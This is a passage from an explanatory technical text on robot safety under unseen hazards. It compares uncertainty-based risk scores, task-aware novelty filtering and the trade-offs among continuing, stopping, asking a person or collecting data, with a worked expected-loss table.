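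The alternatives that worked so well are harder to use against an unseen hazard. A collision predictor needs labelled collisions, which the held-out setting lacks by definition. A distance score needs no collision data, but someone has to know in advance that obstacles are the danger and that a sensor can measure the distance to them. No such sensor exists for the Jenga tower, and a lidar may not distinguish an icy strip of floor from the rest. The distance score's perfect AUROC is also nearly automatic, since the simulator defines a collision by the distance to an obstacle.

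Wang limits the claim to systems that observe only part of their surroundings and whose costs jump at a boundary. In fully observed systems with smooth dynamics, Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better. The sensor-based scores are specific to this environment, and Wang did not test robots that rely on ordinary camera images.

Wang recommends measuring the correlation between a candidate risk score and real outcomes before using the score, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the AUROC is below 0.65. A hazard that nobody has recorded has no outcomes to compare with the score. The nearest substitute is to leave a recorded hazard out of the training data and run Wang's check on it. Failing this check would be a good reason not to rely on the score, even though passing would not prove that it works for the next hazard.

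### Harmless novelty

Treating uncertainty as danger also makes the system avoid things that are new but safe. A robot trained in corridors with white walls may flag every corridor with blue walls.

In 2018, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues proposed a task-aware measure of uncertainty to reduce such false alarms. They start from the observation that an unfamiliar input is not in itself an unsafe situation. Their system has a generative model, trained on the robot's images, and a separate network that predicts whether a planned series of actions will end in a collision. It handles a new image in three steps:

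1. The generative model produces several familiar images that the new one might correspond to.
2. The collision predictor judges the planned actions for each of these images.
3. The spread of its answers, together with the predictor's own uncertainty, becomes the uncertainty score.

An image of a blue corridor might produce several images of white corridors, all of them clear. The collision predictor makes the same prediction for each, so the uncertainty score stays low. If a strange object blocks the way, some of the familiar images may show an obstacle and others an open path. The predictions then differ, and the robot gets a warning. On simulated and real data, the method let robots operate on their own for more of the time at a given rate of avoided crashes, with four different kinds of collision predictor.

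The method is less suited to hazards that are missing from the data. Its predictor has to learn from collisions, so the type of hazard must already be in the data, and only the image can be unfamiliar. Mapping a new image onto familiar ones can also erase the hazard. If every familiar image that resembles a glass door shows an open corridor, all the predictions will indicate that the way is clear.

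A dynamics model allows a simpler version of the same idea when someone can define the danger. Suppose five ensemble members disagree about the car's next $p_y$ by up to 10 centimetres. In the middle of the plane, every prediction is far from the strips, so the disagreement doesn't matter yet. At $p_y = 0.57$, two of the five might put the car inside the upper strip, which is a reason to turn away. The catastrophe penalty in CARL, described earlier, works this way.

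"Unseen hazard" can mean two things. Sometimes the engineer can define the harm exactly, as with $|p_y| > 0.6$, but has no recordings of it. The system can then ignore disagreement that doesn't affect whether the harm occurs within the planning horizon, although it will still miss errors that all members share. At other times, nobody has thought of the danger. Filtering out "irrelevant" novelty is then risky, because the filter's list of dangers doesn't include this one. Keeping any chance of a warning means accepting more false alarms.

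### Continue, stop, ask or collect data

False alarms leave work unfinished. In Seo and colleagues' block task, the filter with the fewest failures left 28% of tasks incomplete. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious an accident would be and how often a flag is right.

Suppose an accident carries a loss of 1,000 units, stopping a loss of 100, and asking a person a loss of 5. The person recognises nine out of ten real hazards, in which case the robot stops, and dismisses every false alarm. If a flag marks a real hazard with probability $p$, the expected loss is $1000p$ for continuing and $5 + 100p + 90p$ for asking. The $100p$ term covers accidents the person fails to prevent, and the $90p$ term covers justified stops.

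| Share of flags that are right | Continue | Stop | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 100 | 119 |
| 16% | 160 | 100 | 35 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 100 | 6 |

Stopping is the best response when most flags are right, and asking is best over a wide range below that. When only one flag in 200 is right, ignoring the detector is slightly better, even though an accident is ten times as bad as a stop. The middle row uses the share of correct flags from the earlier rare-hazard example.

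These calculations hold only if the person has time to answer. In the same example, false flags came about once per second, and nobody can judge new situations at that rate for long. Asking a person works only if the robot can wait safely for the reply and the detector either flags rarely or groups a run of flags into one question.

Some systems can't wait, or even stop. The car's speed is fixed, and it can't drive in circles because its tightest circle is 1.6 metres across and the gap between the strips is only 1.2 metres. Its fallback has to be a path along the gap. This is why UPSi requires each plan to end in a set of states where the system can remain safe. An engineer should work out such a fallback before choosing the threshold, since the fallback determines how early the flag has to come.

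Collecting data is the only response that can permanently remove a false alarm. A penalty preserves the false alarm, because a policy that avoids a region never produces the transitions that would show the region is harmless. Even a large amount of data from other regions may not help, as Young's two-input example showed earlier.

Dyna-SAuR uses a filter that lets the policy act only where the model is certain. New transitions collected at the edge of this region extend it, so the next filter is slightly less restrictive. On the cart and pole, the certain region grew from the starting area to a goal near the end of the track. It grew less on the walking robot, which has 17 state variables, and Eisele and colleagues name exploration in high-dimensional systems as a limitation.

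This gradual approach works best when danger also increases gradually, so that the system can still turn back after a surprising step. It offers little protection when the boundary is sharp and the outcome irreversible, because the first informative transition is the accident itself. Someone can collect failure data for the Jenga tower by knocking it over on purpose and rebuilding it. Data for a car on a public road would have to come from a test track or a simulator, and the model's accuracy would be limited by how closely these resemble the road.
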